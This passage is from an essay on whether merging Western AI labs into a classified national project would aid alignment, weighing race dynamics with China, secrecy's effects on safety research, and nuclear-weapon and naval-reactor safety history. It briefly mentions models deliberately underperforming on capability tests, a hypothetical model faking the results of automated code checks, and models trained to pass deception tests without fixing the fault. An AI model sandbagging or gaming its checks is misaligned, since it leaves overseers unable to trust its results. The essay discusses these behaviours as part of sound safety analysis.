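In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China doesn't yet appear to be racing toward superintelligence. They note that secrecy and technology controls have not reached the level seen in the nuclear arms race, and they trace much of the talk of a race to American companies and officials. If they are right, a merger meant to keep the United States ahead could push China into racing. However, China's public behavior is weak evidence about any secret plans, and China may not have enough chips to respond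 quickly. Forethought names a shortage of compute in China as one way its own forecast could be wrong.

A rival could also catch up by stealing the project's model weights. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend than several labs and could draw on the government's best protection. But it would also be a more attractive target, and serious attacks might come before its defenses were ready. If it grew large enough, it could have more people and buildings to guard than the separate labs did. On balance, Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to keep the weights from terrorists and weaker states than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have an even stronger motive to do so. That matters a lot because how far China is behind determines how long the project can pause.

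*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that good security would only replace the risk of theft with the risk of attack. If China can steal the project's work, the United States loses its lead. If China can't, it may attack the project's data centers or chip factories before the Americans finish, because it expects to be at their mercy afterward. The paper cites a war game about a race to superintelligence in which the states that had fallen behind regularly went to war. China might not attack if it thought it could still win, but then the race would be so close that the time set aside for safety would be "completely absent".

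This objection is strongest against people who expect superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman adopt that assumption from advocates of racing without defending it. Rendall and colleagues, who also oppose a race, see some reasons to doubt that a state would start a preventive war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a country would hesitate to attack a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. Imperfect security might also let spies take some of the project's work but leave it a lead of four or five months. That would cover the pause in the worked example and might not frighten anyone into war.

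### Whether leaders would spend the lead

A government that merged the labs to beat China could find it politically harder to pause, even with a larger lead. Forethought gives this as one reason that a merger might not help. If Congress had founded the program to reach AGI first and the director asked it for three months without capabilities research, opponents would say that the program's purpose was to stay ahead and that this was the worst time to give up the lead. OpenAI didn't have to persuade a legislature when it put its largest planned training run on hold in 2026.

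Rendall and colleagues make a similar complaint about Aschenbrenner's plan, which works only if the United States treats safety as an important goal. They say the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. A different administration might care more, but a lead that takes years to build could easily pass to officials who never agreed to use it for alignment.

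Leaders who want to pause also need to know how far ahead they are, which Barnett and Scher explain is difficult. A rival can make its models deliberately underperform on tests, or lock their best abilities behind a password. Researchers have no general way to establish the upper limit of a model's abilities, and a secret project may not show up in any comparison. Suppose American intelligence agencies estimate that the lead is between one and eight months. The pause in the worked example gives up 2.4 months of progress, so the US would stay ahead if its lead were eight months but fall behind China if it were one. A cautious general would assume the lead is one month and decide not to pause.

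Even if the project does pause, three months may not be enough. Barnett and Scher think some safety problems could take years or decades to solve, and that "racing sets us up to solve only the easiest problems". A rushed project could fix the faults its tests reveal but miss those nobody has had time to look for. Their position depends on the view that alignment is very hard and that losing control is the default outcome. Someone who expects a few months of intense work to solve the main problems would value the pause much more.

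Katzke and Futerman add that a race is most likely to produce a decisive lead if AI improves extremely fast. Methods that control today's models may then fail on systems many times more capable, and researchers would have very little time to develop replacements. Each month of the project's lead would therefore be less useful for alignment. Automated researchers could offset part of this, but only if they sped up alignment research as much as everything else.

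Barnett and Scher note that a single project would make it simpler to slow or halt American AI development, since the government would have fewer developers to coordinate. The project could also assign staff to build the technology for enforcing a halt. The two also suggest preparing detailed research tasks ahead of time, so that automated researchers could start on alignment as soon as they were good enough. Preparing seems sensible under any arrangement, since a project might otherwise spend the first month of a three-month pause deciding what to work on. Still, Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control as high both for a national project and for private companies under light regulation.

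### Slowing down without a merger

The three labs in the worked example could do the same 855 unit-months of alignment work without merging if they raised their alignment shares to 80% for the same three months. Each would need assurance that the others were doing so too, which the government could provide through regulation. Forethought considers such regulation fairly feasible but admits that good rules are hard to write in so young a field. Without pooled chips, the labs would have less of a lead over China, but they might also be less likely to provoke it.

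Companies have begun to discuss such arrangements. In November 2026 OpenAI's Pachocki proposed that each lab commit to limits based partly on how well its models predict text after their first stage of training. A lab wouldn't cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its AI. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but said that this one has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan warned that developers might respond by relying more on reinforcement learning, which could bring other alignment risks. Leaders of a national project who wanted to slow down would face the same difficulty, because they would have to define which work had to stop.

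A merger would also end any competition between labs to look safer. Forethought notes that rival companies have reasons to scrutinize each other's models and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. They can also win customers with safer products, if customers can tell the difference. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it works through hiring. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. After a few such messages, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

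Amodei runs a company that a merger would absorb, so he has an incentive to think that competition helps. The effect he describes is plausible, but it mostly rewards practices that job candidates or customers can see. A lab could attract both by publishing good papers while its alignment share stayed at 6%. Amodei now thinks that companies need to slow down and wants democratic governments to help set the pace. He also insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, so his plan would still need either a lead over China or an agreement with it.

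Forethought's best guess is that merging the Western labs would probably do more harm than good, mainly because concentrating power in one project tied closely to the government would make a coup easier. The authors doubt that a merger would reduce the risk of AI takeover much, because they expect China to speed up and think that regulation and competition over safety could limit the harm from racing among Western labs. They describe the work as a rough note and the overall effect as very unclear. They say they could be wrong if only a single project could be made secure, if regulators failed to restrain separate companies, or if China couldn't keep up. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, lower than many of their colleagues would. A reader who thinks the chance is much higher has reason to value extra alignment time more than they do.

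They think the design of the arrangement matters more than the number of projects. They suggest a central project that would carry out only safety tests and the first stage of training, and would share nearly state-of-the-art models with private companies to adapt and sell. They also suggest leaving the labs separate but requiring each one to get approval from a central body before training a much more capable model. If that body could legally withhold approval for three months, it could give alignment researchers a pause without merging the labs, although it would need a separate rule to make the companies use the time for alignment.

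## How classification changes safety research

A government that merged its AI labs to stay ahead of China would probably classify much of their work to stop China from copying it. In the United States, officials classify information when they judge that its release would damage national security, and the government can prosecute people who leak it. People can see classified information only if they have a security clearance, which requires a background check, and a "need to know" the information for their job. These rules could protect the lead over China that alignment researchers would need for a pause in development, but they would also limit who can do the research and who can check it.

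### Fewer researchers who know less

The United States normally gives security clearances only to citizens, and many alignment researchers working there are foreigners. Others could get a clearance but wouldn't accept the limits on publishing. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes the policy researcher Helen Toner, who expects government restrictions on publishing would lead a significant number of researchers to work elsewhere. A secret project would lose capabilities researchers for the same reasons, but probably not as many, because a smaller share of them work in universities and nonprofits.

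Those who stay would work under compartmentalization, which limits each person in a secret program to the information they need for their own task. This makes spying harder, but it can also leave people unaware of a hazard they are handling.

During the Second World War, workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium for the atomic bomb without knowing what could set off a chain reaction. A chain reaction starts when enough uranium-235 is close together for the neutrons from each splitting atom to split at least one more. In his 1975 lecture *Los Alamos from Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman said that Army officers knew roughly how much uranium a bomb required, and saw no danger because the plant would never hold that much in one place. They didn't know that a reaction can start with much less uranium when it is dissolved in water, because water slows neutrons and slow neutrons split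 uranium-235 far more readily. The radiation from such a reaction could have killed people nearby, though it wouldn't have exploded like a bomb.

Emilio Segrè, a physicist visiting from Los Alamos, noticed the problem, and Feynman went to explain it. He told the officers that Los Alamos couldn't take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff understood how the hazard worked. A colonel thought for about five minutes and agreed, and the engineers then redesigned the plant. Feynman told this story thirty years later and enjoyed telling it, so the dialogue may be embellished.

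The workers could have been taught the basic physics they needed without learning how to build a bomb. The officers who decided what the workers needed to know didn't understand the danger. A secret AI project could easily repeat this mistake. Suppose one team rewards a model for passing automated checks on its code and notices that it sometimes fakes the results. Another team uses the same model to test its successor. If a security officer decides that the second team doesn't need to know about the first team's training methods, the second team may trust test results that the model has faked.

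Alignment researchers may be especially hard to fit into compartments, because a fault can come from any stage of training and show up in an unrelated task. They would need access to nearly everything, which would also make them the most valuable people for a spy to recruit.

### Accidents that outsiders couldn't learn from

On September 29, 1957, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium plant in the Urals. Its cooling had failed and the liquid had evaporated, leaving explosive salts. The Soviet government eventually moved around 10,000 people out of the contaminated area but didn't acknowledge the accident until 1989.

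The émigré biologist Zhores Medvedev wrote about the disaster in 1976, and some Western experts dismissed the story. Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach, of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reconstructed much of what had happened in *Science* in 1980, partly from Soviet papers on contaminated lakes and wildlife that omitted the source of the contamination. By then, engineers abroad had been storing similar waste in tanks for more than two decades without a full account of how the Soviet tank had exploded.

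The other accident happened in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the KGB took the hospital records. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, kept tissue samples and notes, and published their findings with colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 1993. In 1994, Meselson and colleagues showed in *Science* that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the same day. Some fell ill as late as six weeks after breathing in the spores. Doctors elsewhere needed this evidence to decide how long to give antibiotics after an exposure, but secrecy delayed it by some fifteen years.

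Both accidents happened in a dictatorship without a free press, and at Sverdlovsk the government was also hiding a weapons program that broke a treaty. A democratic government would find it harder to hide an accident for so long. But these accidents left sick people and poisoned land that outsiders could find. If a model deceived its operators inside a guarded data center and they caught it in time, there might be no trace outside the building.

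Staff who thought managers were ignoring such incidents couldn't tell a reporter without risking prosecution. They would have to complain to their superiors, an inspector general or a cleared legislator, and how well that worked would depend on the project's whistleblower protections. Much of what the public knows about OpenAI's broken promise of compute for its Superalignment team comes from people who left or talked to journalists. In a classified project, both the promise and the shortfall might have been secret.

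### What secrecy can add

The strongest argument for secrecy is that it protects model weights. A rival that stole them would get a finished model without paying to train it, and the project could suddenly lose its lead. But guarding the weights mostly means controlling files and the machines that hold them, so a project could do that and still publish a paper explaining how its model had fooled a test.

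Some findings are dangerous in themselves, such as a reliable way to get a model to help make a biological weapon. Researchers with clearances can record these in full and share them with everyone responsible for a fix. Private companies already withhold some safety information for similar reasons. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of it could help malicious actors, while other details, such as compute and training, are commercially sensitive. The company's answer is to give outside evaluators deep access and let them publish their conclusions.

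Giving outside evaluators access creates its own security risk. In a security update, METR (2026) described two near-misses. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A foreign intelligence service would try harder if METR held the secrets of a national project, so a government might let evaluators work only at its own guarded sites.

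People may also be more candid when they aren't writing for the public. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version that METR read gave a central estimate just under two. It said this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. The public statement didn't disclose how close to two the company's estimate was.

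Staff on a secret project wouldn't have to reassure customers or investors, so they might describe bad results more frankly. But they would still have to impress the officials who control the budget, and those officials might have no outside critic to tell them that a reassuring memo was wrong.

### What a company's redactions cost outsiders

METR's assessment of Anthropic in the fall of 2026 is the best current example of how secrecy affects outside review at an AI developer. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data, but didn't get to try the unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier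 rate, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

Anthropic's redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress, some key intermediate measures, and details of forecasts and bottlenecks. The remaining evidence was mostly an analysis of benchmark scores, which put progress at 1.1 to 2.9 times its old rate, depending on the assumptions. From that analysis alone, a reader couldn't tell whether progress had barely sped up or nearly tripled.

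Details about bottlenecks matter a lot for alignment because they help show whether AI research will keep accelerating, and so how much time is left. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) reads METR's report as finding no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. He regrets that Anthropic removed the analysis behind this finding, but prefers a redacted report to none.

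Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. In November the British Parliament's business committee asked about the redactions, and a week later White (2026), who heads Anthropic's office for the UK and Ireland, wrote back refusing to hand over the full report. White accepted that outsiders will find the work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

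Classification would probably be worse for the public. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted material and whether important findings depended on it. A government could forbid even that, or keep the whole assessment secret. Legislators might learn more, though, because Congress's intelligence committees regularly see classified material, whereas Anthropic could turn down the British committee's request. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the company for the full report. For a state project, cleared members of Congress might have a right to see such a document from the start, although few could judge it without expert help.

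Finding independent experts is also harder when only a few people have access. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so METR disclosed this and had a colleague with no such conflict review that person's work. A classified project would draw its staff and inspectors from an even smaller group, so more of them would have worked together or hoped to. METR also warned that companies could deny it access in future if it criticized their redactions. That risk would be more serious for an evaluator with only one possible client.

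### Publishing alignment and hiding capabilities

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* proposes that states keep their capabilities research secret but publish their alignment methods, including training code, tests and the results of attempts to make models misbehave. It also calls for mandatory disclosure of alignment failures. It argues that a better way to detect deception doesn't help anyone train a bigger model, so publishing it would preserve the country's lead while making its rivals less likely to lose control of their own systems. The essay considers any loss of lead very small compared with the reduction in catastrophic risk.

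That claim is too strong, and the essay itself admits that some methods improve capabilities too. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Alignment researchers helped develop the method, and it also made chatbots much more useful. Even results that look like pure alignment work can give a rival something else:

| Result | How it could help alignment elsewhere | What else a rival could gain |
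|---|---|---|
| Tools for examining a model's internal workings | Finding the cause of a fault | Ideas for a more efficient model |
| Tests for deception | Checking other models for the same fault | A way to train models to pass without fixing the fault |
| Results of attempts to make a model misbehave | Finding weaknesses that models share | Ways to attack a model used by the publisher's military |
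| Training methods | Making models follow intentions more closely | More useful commercial and military agents |
| Reports of alignment failures | Learning what to watch for | Evidence of what a secret model can do |

Anthropic's redactions are a good practical test of the proposal. METR did its assessment to help people understand risk, but Anthropic judged that most of the best evidence could speed up other developers. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic redacted the right material, but a government in a security race would have at least as much reason to be cautious about publishing such evidence.

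For methods that help both safety and capabilities, the essay suggests removing the details that help capabilities, and accepting a small benefit to rivals where this is impossible. These small benefits can add up. Suppose each such paper saves a rival two days of work. A project with a three-month lead that needs 2.4 months of it for a pause, as in the earlier worked example, has about 18 days to spare, which nine papers would use up. On the essay's reasoning, those papers would also make the rival safer. That matters a good deal if the rival is close behind and careless, since its loss of control could harm everyone.

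The essay proposes that an independent authority resembling NIST, the US standards agency, make these decisions. Its reviewers would need clearances as well as expertise, because they would have to see the secret research to judge what a paper gave away. They would also have an incentive to block too much, since they could lose their jobs for approving a paper that helped China, but nobody would blame them for holding back a useful one. It could help to set a deadline after which a paper is published unless the reviewers have given a specific reason to stop it. The essay concedes that agencies won't agree to any of this voluntarily, so legislators would have to require it.

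The proposal still seems better than classifying everything. A national project would lose very little by publishing many results about how models fail. But a rule that alignment work is public doesn't settle the difficult cases, where the most useful alignment method is also what makes a model worth deploying.

### The effect on the alignment share

Outsiders already have trouble learning what share of its resources a private company devotes to alignment. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic's figure of 6% for safety work is therefore still self-reported. Anthropic has said that it plans to let outside evaluators monitor measures of this kind.

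A classified project could publish the share of its computing that goes to alignment without revealing its research. The computing logs that Dean and Larsen propose would record who ran each job and on which model, while the public would see only how the total was divided. A government could even keep the total secret and publish a single percentage, but auditors with security clearances would have to check what officials counted as alignment.

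Secrecy can also make the share of a project's labor that goes to alignment a poor measure of how much useful alignment work it has. Suppose a project has 1,000 units of research labor, uses 60 of them for alignment, and benefits from another 40 units of alignment research by universities and nonprofits. If classification cuts those researchers off from the project's models and their work stops being useful to it, the project has to raise its own alignment work to 100 units to make up for the loss. Its alignment share rises from 6% to 10% with no gain in safety.

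Secrecy's effect on alignment's share of research staff depends partly on who leaves. If a project with 940 capabilities researchers and 60 alignment researchers lost 30% of its capabilities researchers and 50% of its alignment researchers, 658 and 30 would remain, and alignment's share would fall from 6% to 4.4%. If both groups shrank by the same proportion, the share would stay at 6%.

These losses would affect alignment's share less once AI systems did most of the research, because a director could assign more chips to alignment without waiting for anyone's clearance. The project would still need people to judge the results, and clearance rules make those people scarce. Secrecy would also make the share easier to cut. A director who wanted to move chips from alignment to capabilities wouldn't have to worry about newspapers, customers or job candidates, and staff who objected could complain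 only to people with clearances. So classification would probably lower the share if the project's leaders wanted to race, but leaders who already cared about alignment could keep it high in secret.

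## How nuclear weapons and naval reactor programs funded safety

The US government's secret nuclear programs provide more than eighty years of evidence on how officials pay for safety when outsiders can't watch. In the weapons program, engineers often found a fix within a few years, but the military sometimes took decades to adopt it. The Navy's reactor program held up work until its engineers accepted that a reactor was safe. Both programs were secret and competed with the Soviet Union, so the difference must come from something else, mainly who had the power to say no.

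### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a fission bomb might get hot enough to make nitrogen in the air undergo fusion, in which atomic nuclei join and release energy. If that energy heated the neighboring air enough, the reaction could spread across the planet. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* reports that Teller took his concern to Hans Bethe, head of the Manhattan Project's theoretical division, and to other physicists. He later had Emil Konopinski work through the problem at Los Alamos. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes Bethe's recollection in 1991 that Konopinski showed ignition to be "incredibly impossible". Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that the physicists had settled the matter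 before the Trinity test of July 1945, when Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the explosion would wipe out life on Earth.

Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the calculation in 1946 as Los Alamos report LA-602. It compares how fast hot air loses energy with how fast fusion could replace it:

*S* = energy lost per second ÷ energy gained per second

The reaction can spread only if *S* is below 1. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed the nuclei would react almost every time they touched, and each reaction would release 17.7 million electron volts, a high figure for the reactions they considered. The main energy loss came from electrons, which give off radiation when they pass close to nuclei. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes.

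Losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, and *S* fell to about 1.6 at around 100 billion degrees. But heating enough air to that temperature would have taken more than a thousand tonnes of fissile material, all perfectly burned, and the Trinity bomb contained only about six kilograms of plutonium.

LA-602 still ends by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and its experimental basis was weak. The government had gone ahead with Trinity a year earlier based on similar calculations. This safety research took only the time of a handful of physicists and didn't delay the bomb. Nobody had a reason to resist it, and a general who wanted to win the war had as much interest in the answer as anyone else.

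### Two deaths at Los Alamos

The same laboratory was much more careless about a smaller hazard. To find out how close a bomb core was to criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, its physicists surrounded the core by hand with materials that reflected neutrons back into it.

*Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents* (Malenfant, 1996) describes four accidents between July 1945 and May 1946. In two of them, physicists dropped a piece of uranium through a ring of uranium hydride and got a larger burst of radiation than they expected. They were standing behind a concrete wall, so they understood the danger. On August 21, 1945, Harry Daghlian was stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a plutonium core, with only a security guard nearby, when the core went critical. He died 25 days later. Los Alamos then prohibited people from doing dangerous experiments alone,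 but still allowed them to do the experiments by hand.

On May 21, 1946, a colleague asked Louis Slotin to demonstrate the procedure. Slotin offered to do it "in about two minutes" using beryllium shells. The upper shell slipped and there was a blue flash. Slotin threw the shell off, which stopped the reaction. Seven other people were exposed. Slotin died nine days later. The Nuclear Museum notes that the same core had killed Daghlian.

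The laboratory's deputy director suspended all hand assemblies until the staff had a building where they could work by remote control. From 1947 they ran these experiments from about a quarter of a mile away. The change required no difficult invention, and Los Alamos could have made it after the first death. Malenfant considers management negligent for failing to introduce proper controls after the earlier accidents.

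Raemer Schreiber, a physicist who was in the room with Slotin, wrote a report a week later. He said Slotin had nominally complied with the rules, and he doubted that new rules would prevent more accidents. He wanted staff to circulate a detailed plan for each new assembly to several people, any of whom could veto it. He also wanted observers whose job was to stop anything hazardous, and he suggested moving people to other work once they stopped being nervous.

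### One-point safety

In the first bombs, the fissile core stayed outside the explosive until shortly before use, often until the plane was in the air. A crash before then could set off the explosive but couldn't cause a nuclear explosion. In the mid-1950s the United States moved to sealed weapons, which had the core inside the explosive from the day they left the factory. These weapons used scarce fissile material more efficiently and were ready much faster.

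Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, explains the hazard this created. Stevens led the nuclear safety department at Sandia, which engineers most of the non-nuclear parts of US weapons, so his history is a participant's account. A bomb detonates its explosive at several points at once to squeeze the core evenly. If a fire or crash sets off the explosive, it will almost certainly do so at a single point. A weapon is one-point safe if such a detonation produces no significant nuclear yield, which the standard defines as more than the equivalent of four pounds of TNT.

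Designers learned early that they couldn't take this for granted. In a 1957 test called Pascal-A, they detonated a complete bomb at one point, and Citizendium's *One-point safe criterion* gives its yield as 55 tons, more than 25,000 times the limit. They changed their designs over the next few years. The United States suspended nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961, but Los Alamos continued to check one-point safety with small secret experiments whose nuclear yield was less than a pound of TNT.

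The standard didn't set a firm probability until April 1968. Before then, engineers sometimes reached the usual target of one in a million by multiplying two estimates. Suppose a detonation that starts at one especially dangerous spot in the explosive has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a nuclear yield. If the chance of its starting there is also 1 in 1,000, the product is 1 in 1,000,000. The 1968 standard ruled out this method. It requires that the chance of a nuclear yield be no more than one in a million if the explosive detonates at any one point, including the most dangerous one. For the spot in this example, that is a thousand times stricter. Stevens thinks the old calculation shows how multiplying probabilities can hide errors in the estimates.

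Some safety devices also made weapons less likely to work. A warhead for the Navy's Polaris missiles depended on a mechanical device to prevent an accidental nuclear explosion. By the mid-1960s, the device was so faulty that officials had almost no confidence the warhead would explode when fired. The Livermore laboratory spent four years trying to fix it, and the Navy had to replace every one. After that, commanders had good reason to be wary when engineers proposed safety improvements.

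### Locks that need a code

In the late 1950s the United States stationed nuclear weapons with its NATO allies in Europe, and members of Congress worried that somebody might use one without the president's permission. A permissive action link is a lock inside a weapon that keeps it from being armed until someone enters a code.

Sandia had already developed a suitable switch by 1960, for a different purpose. Harold Agnew of Los Alamos saw how it worked, then traveled to Europe with the congressional committee that oversaw nuclear weapons, and realized it could solve the committee's problem. Three high-level Pentagon studies followed in 1961 and 1962, some of which found no need for a device. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the US nuclear weapons in NATO, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that built the weapons, received an extra $23 million for the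 work. Stevens says the first kits were ready about seven months after the money became available.

Locks reached other US forces much more slowly. Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers, resisted them for nearly twenty years, and the Navy's submarine missiles went without them throughout the Cold War. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. They were partly right, because batteries in the early equipment ran down without warning and left weapons locked.

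A president could therefore get a safety device into service within a year or so, provided he ordered it himself and supplied new money. When the armed services had a choice, they put readiness ahead of safety.

### Crashes, and the bombs that stayed on alert

Neither one-point safety nor locks addressed the risk that a crash or fire might send electricity to all of a bomb's detonators at once. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. The physicist Sidney Drell later said that a single switch had prevented a full nuclear explosion in one of them by staying off. Stevens reports that Sandia had already designed a modification kit that would have improved the bomb's response to such an accident, but the Air Force had not yet installed it. The military then took bombs of this type off deployment until it had modified them, but Stevens knew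 of no procedure for checking that such kits were installed promptly.

In January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refueling plane over Palomares, Spain. The explosive in two of the bomber's four bombs went off and scattered plutonium, and the United States shipped home about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and plants. Two years later another B-52 crashed on the ice near Thule, Greenland, and the explosive in all four of its bombs detonated. Neither accident produced a nuclear yield, which is some evidence that the work on one-point safety had succeeded. Strategic Air Command cut back its round-the-clock flights of armed bombers after Palomares, partly because they were expensive and missiles had made them less important, and ended them after Thule.

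In March 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon official who oversaw nuclear weapons, set new limits on the chance of accidental detonation from electrical faults. The usual limit had been one in a million, but it didn't specify whether that was per weapon, per year or per accident. If it was per weapon, a stockpile of 10,000 had about a 1 in 100 chance of an accidental explosion. Walske's standard allowed a chance of one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions and one in a million for each accident. He wrote that, as he understood it, the new standard would not add to the time or cost of developing weapons.

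Sandia gave Stevens a small team to find a way of meeting it. The team tried to list everything that could go wrong in a simple electrical system, using the diagram of an electric stove, and found far too many possibilities to analyze. It then tested real parts and learned that overheated circuit boards could char and start conducting electricity in unexpected places. So the engineers stopped trying to predict every fault and looked for a design that would fail safely. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, names its three principles:

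- Isolation means that barriers keep stray electricity away from the detonators.
- Incompatibility means that the switch through the barrier responds only to a signal that a fire or lightning strike wouldn't imitate.
- Inoperability means that in extreme conditions some essential part breaks before the barrier does.

The design was ready by about 1972. In November 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, urged the AEC to retire or modify seven types of weapon carried by aircraft and to replace four others. Some of his colleagues had opposed the idea, saying it would imply that Sandia's earlier work was imperfect, that new weapons would replace the old ones eventually, and that the money would be better spent on research. Stevens says officials mostly responded with delay, demanding more studies. His colleagues had briefed about 5,000 people by 1990.

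The AEC and its successors paid for the weapons, while the armed services decided what they needed and kept the finished weapons. The Air Force supported new safety devices if they required no changes to existing aircraft, no extra work for crews and no Air Force money. In 1979 the Pentagon agreed to modify some older bombs, as long as the cost didn't interfere with buying new ones. Work on the most worrying type began in 1984 and stopped a year later when the money ran out. Even when a weapon had the new devices, they weren't always used. The Air Force put one model of the B61 bomb on old F-4 fighters that couldn't send the special signal its safety switch needed, so crews bypassed the switch while the planes stood on alert.

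The last fight concerned the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried on alert. A 1988 review for the Energy Department warned that "attention to safety has waned". Sandia's president signed a letter of concern the next year, but he softened the wording, sent it to a lower-ranking official than his staff had proposed, and got no answer. Senator John Glenn then visited Sandia for a briefing, which Stevens attributes to serendipity. Glenn raised the matter with the energy secretary, and in May 1990 *The Washington Post* reported that the missiles were still on alert. In June a House committee asked Drell and two other physicists to investigate, and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the missiles off the bombers.

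In December 1990, the Drell panel recommended modern safety features throughout the stockpile and criticized the government for neglecting serious problems it had known about for at least a decade. The government didn't always follow the panel's advice. The warheads on US submarine missiles still use a conventional explosive that detonates more easily than the kind the panel favored, because the safer kind would add weight and reduce the missiles' range.

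| Hazard | Known | Fix available | In use | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criticality accidents | By 1945 | 1945 | 1947 | Habit and overconfidence |
| Nuclear yield from a one-point detonation | Mid-1950s | About 1960 | 1960s, with a firm probability from 1968 | Failed designs and limits on testing |
| Unauthorized use | Late 1950s | 1960 | 1962 in NATO, about 1980 on US bombers | Fear that locks would stop weapons working |
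| Electrical detonation in a crash or fire | 1961, and much better by 1970 | About 1972 | New bombs from 1976, old ones off alert by 1990 | Cost, and military control of deployed weapons |

The longest delays came after the technical problem had been solved, so a larger research budget wouldn't have shortened them much. Secrecy made matters worse because compartmentalization kept many accident reports from the weapons' designers.

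Safety engineers had more influence when weapons needed their approval. Robert Peurifoy, who ran weapon development at Sandia, refused to approve new bombs and warheads without the new safety devices, and most new designs had them by the 1980s. Formal dissent could also work. In 1970 Richard Shay, who represented the AEC in a safety study group, was the only member who still objected that a knowledgeable sailor could tamper with the launch circuits of a Polaris missile. He had someone show how easily a person could cut through the metal shield, and the Navy had to spend millions of dollars on changes.

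### Rickover's reactors

Hyman Rickover ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion program from 1949 to 1982. He held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, so he was responsible for both the design and operation of the reactors. His organization, Naval Reactors, chose and trained the officers and approved the parts. It also kept representatives at the shipyards who reported to him rather than to the yards' managers.

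Rickover used his authority to stop work in September 1954, when a small steam pipe burst during a dockside test of the *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine. The shipyard had installed the wrong kind of pipe and couldn't tell where else it had done so. Rickover had the shipyard tear out and replace all the suspect piping, although the country was waiting for the ship. He also sent reactor designs to the AEC's independent committee on reactor safety, so people outside his organization could look for mistakes.

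He kept the job for 33 years, and federal rules now give his successors eight-year terms. A director who stays that long will probably still be there when a shortcut causes trouble. Most military officers change posts every two or three years, which Stevens regards as a weakness in how the services looked after weapons. But many engineers at Sandia also spent their whole careers there and couldn't get old bombs off alert, so long tenure seems to help mainly when it comes with authority.

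US naval reactors have run for more than 7,000 reactor-years, and the Navy says none has had an accident that harmed people or the environment. Other military reactors have had fatal accidents. In January 1961 a small Army reactor in Idaho, SL-1, exploded and killed its three operators after one of them lifted the central control rod too far by hand. That July the Soviet submarine *K-19* lost cooling to a reactor, and eight of the men who repaired it died of radiation sickness within weeks. In 1985 a reactor on another Soviet submarine exploded during refueling and killed ten people.

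Rickover said he was strict partly because he believed one serious accident could turn Congress and the public against nuclear ships, and ports might refuse to admit them. Crews also lived a few meters from the reactor, and a submarine under the Arctic ice needed it to keep working, so safety and the mission required much the same engineering. But the Soviet Navy had similar reasons to avoid accidents and had several anyway, so a strong motive wasn't enough. Rickover also had the power to delay a ship that political leaders wanted urgently.

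Giving one person so much power has drawbacks. Critics complained that Rickover was slow to accept new technology, and in 1985 the Navy censured him for taking gifts from a shipbuilder that his office supervised. A program that relies on a strict director for safety could also become less safe under a careless successor.

### SUBSAFE after the *Thresher*

Rickover's rules covered the reactor but not the rest of the submarine. On April 10, 1963, the *Thresher* sank during a deep dive with 129 people aboard. Investigators concluded that a seawater pipe had probably failed in the engine room. The water apparently caused an electrical fault that shut down the reactor, and ice then blocked the compressed air that should have emptied the ballast tanks and brought the ship to the surface.

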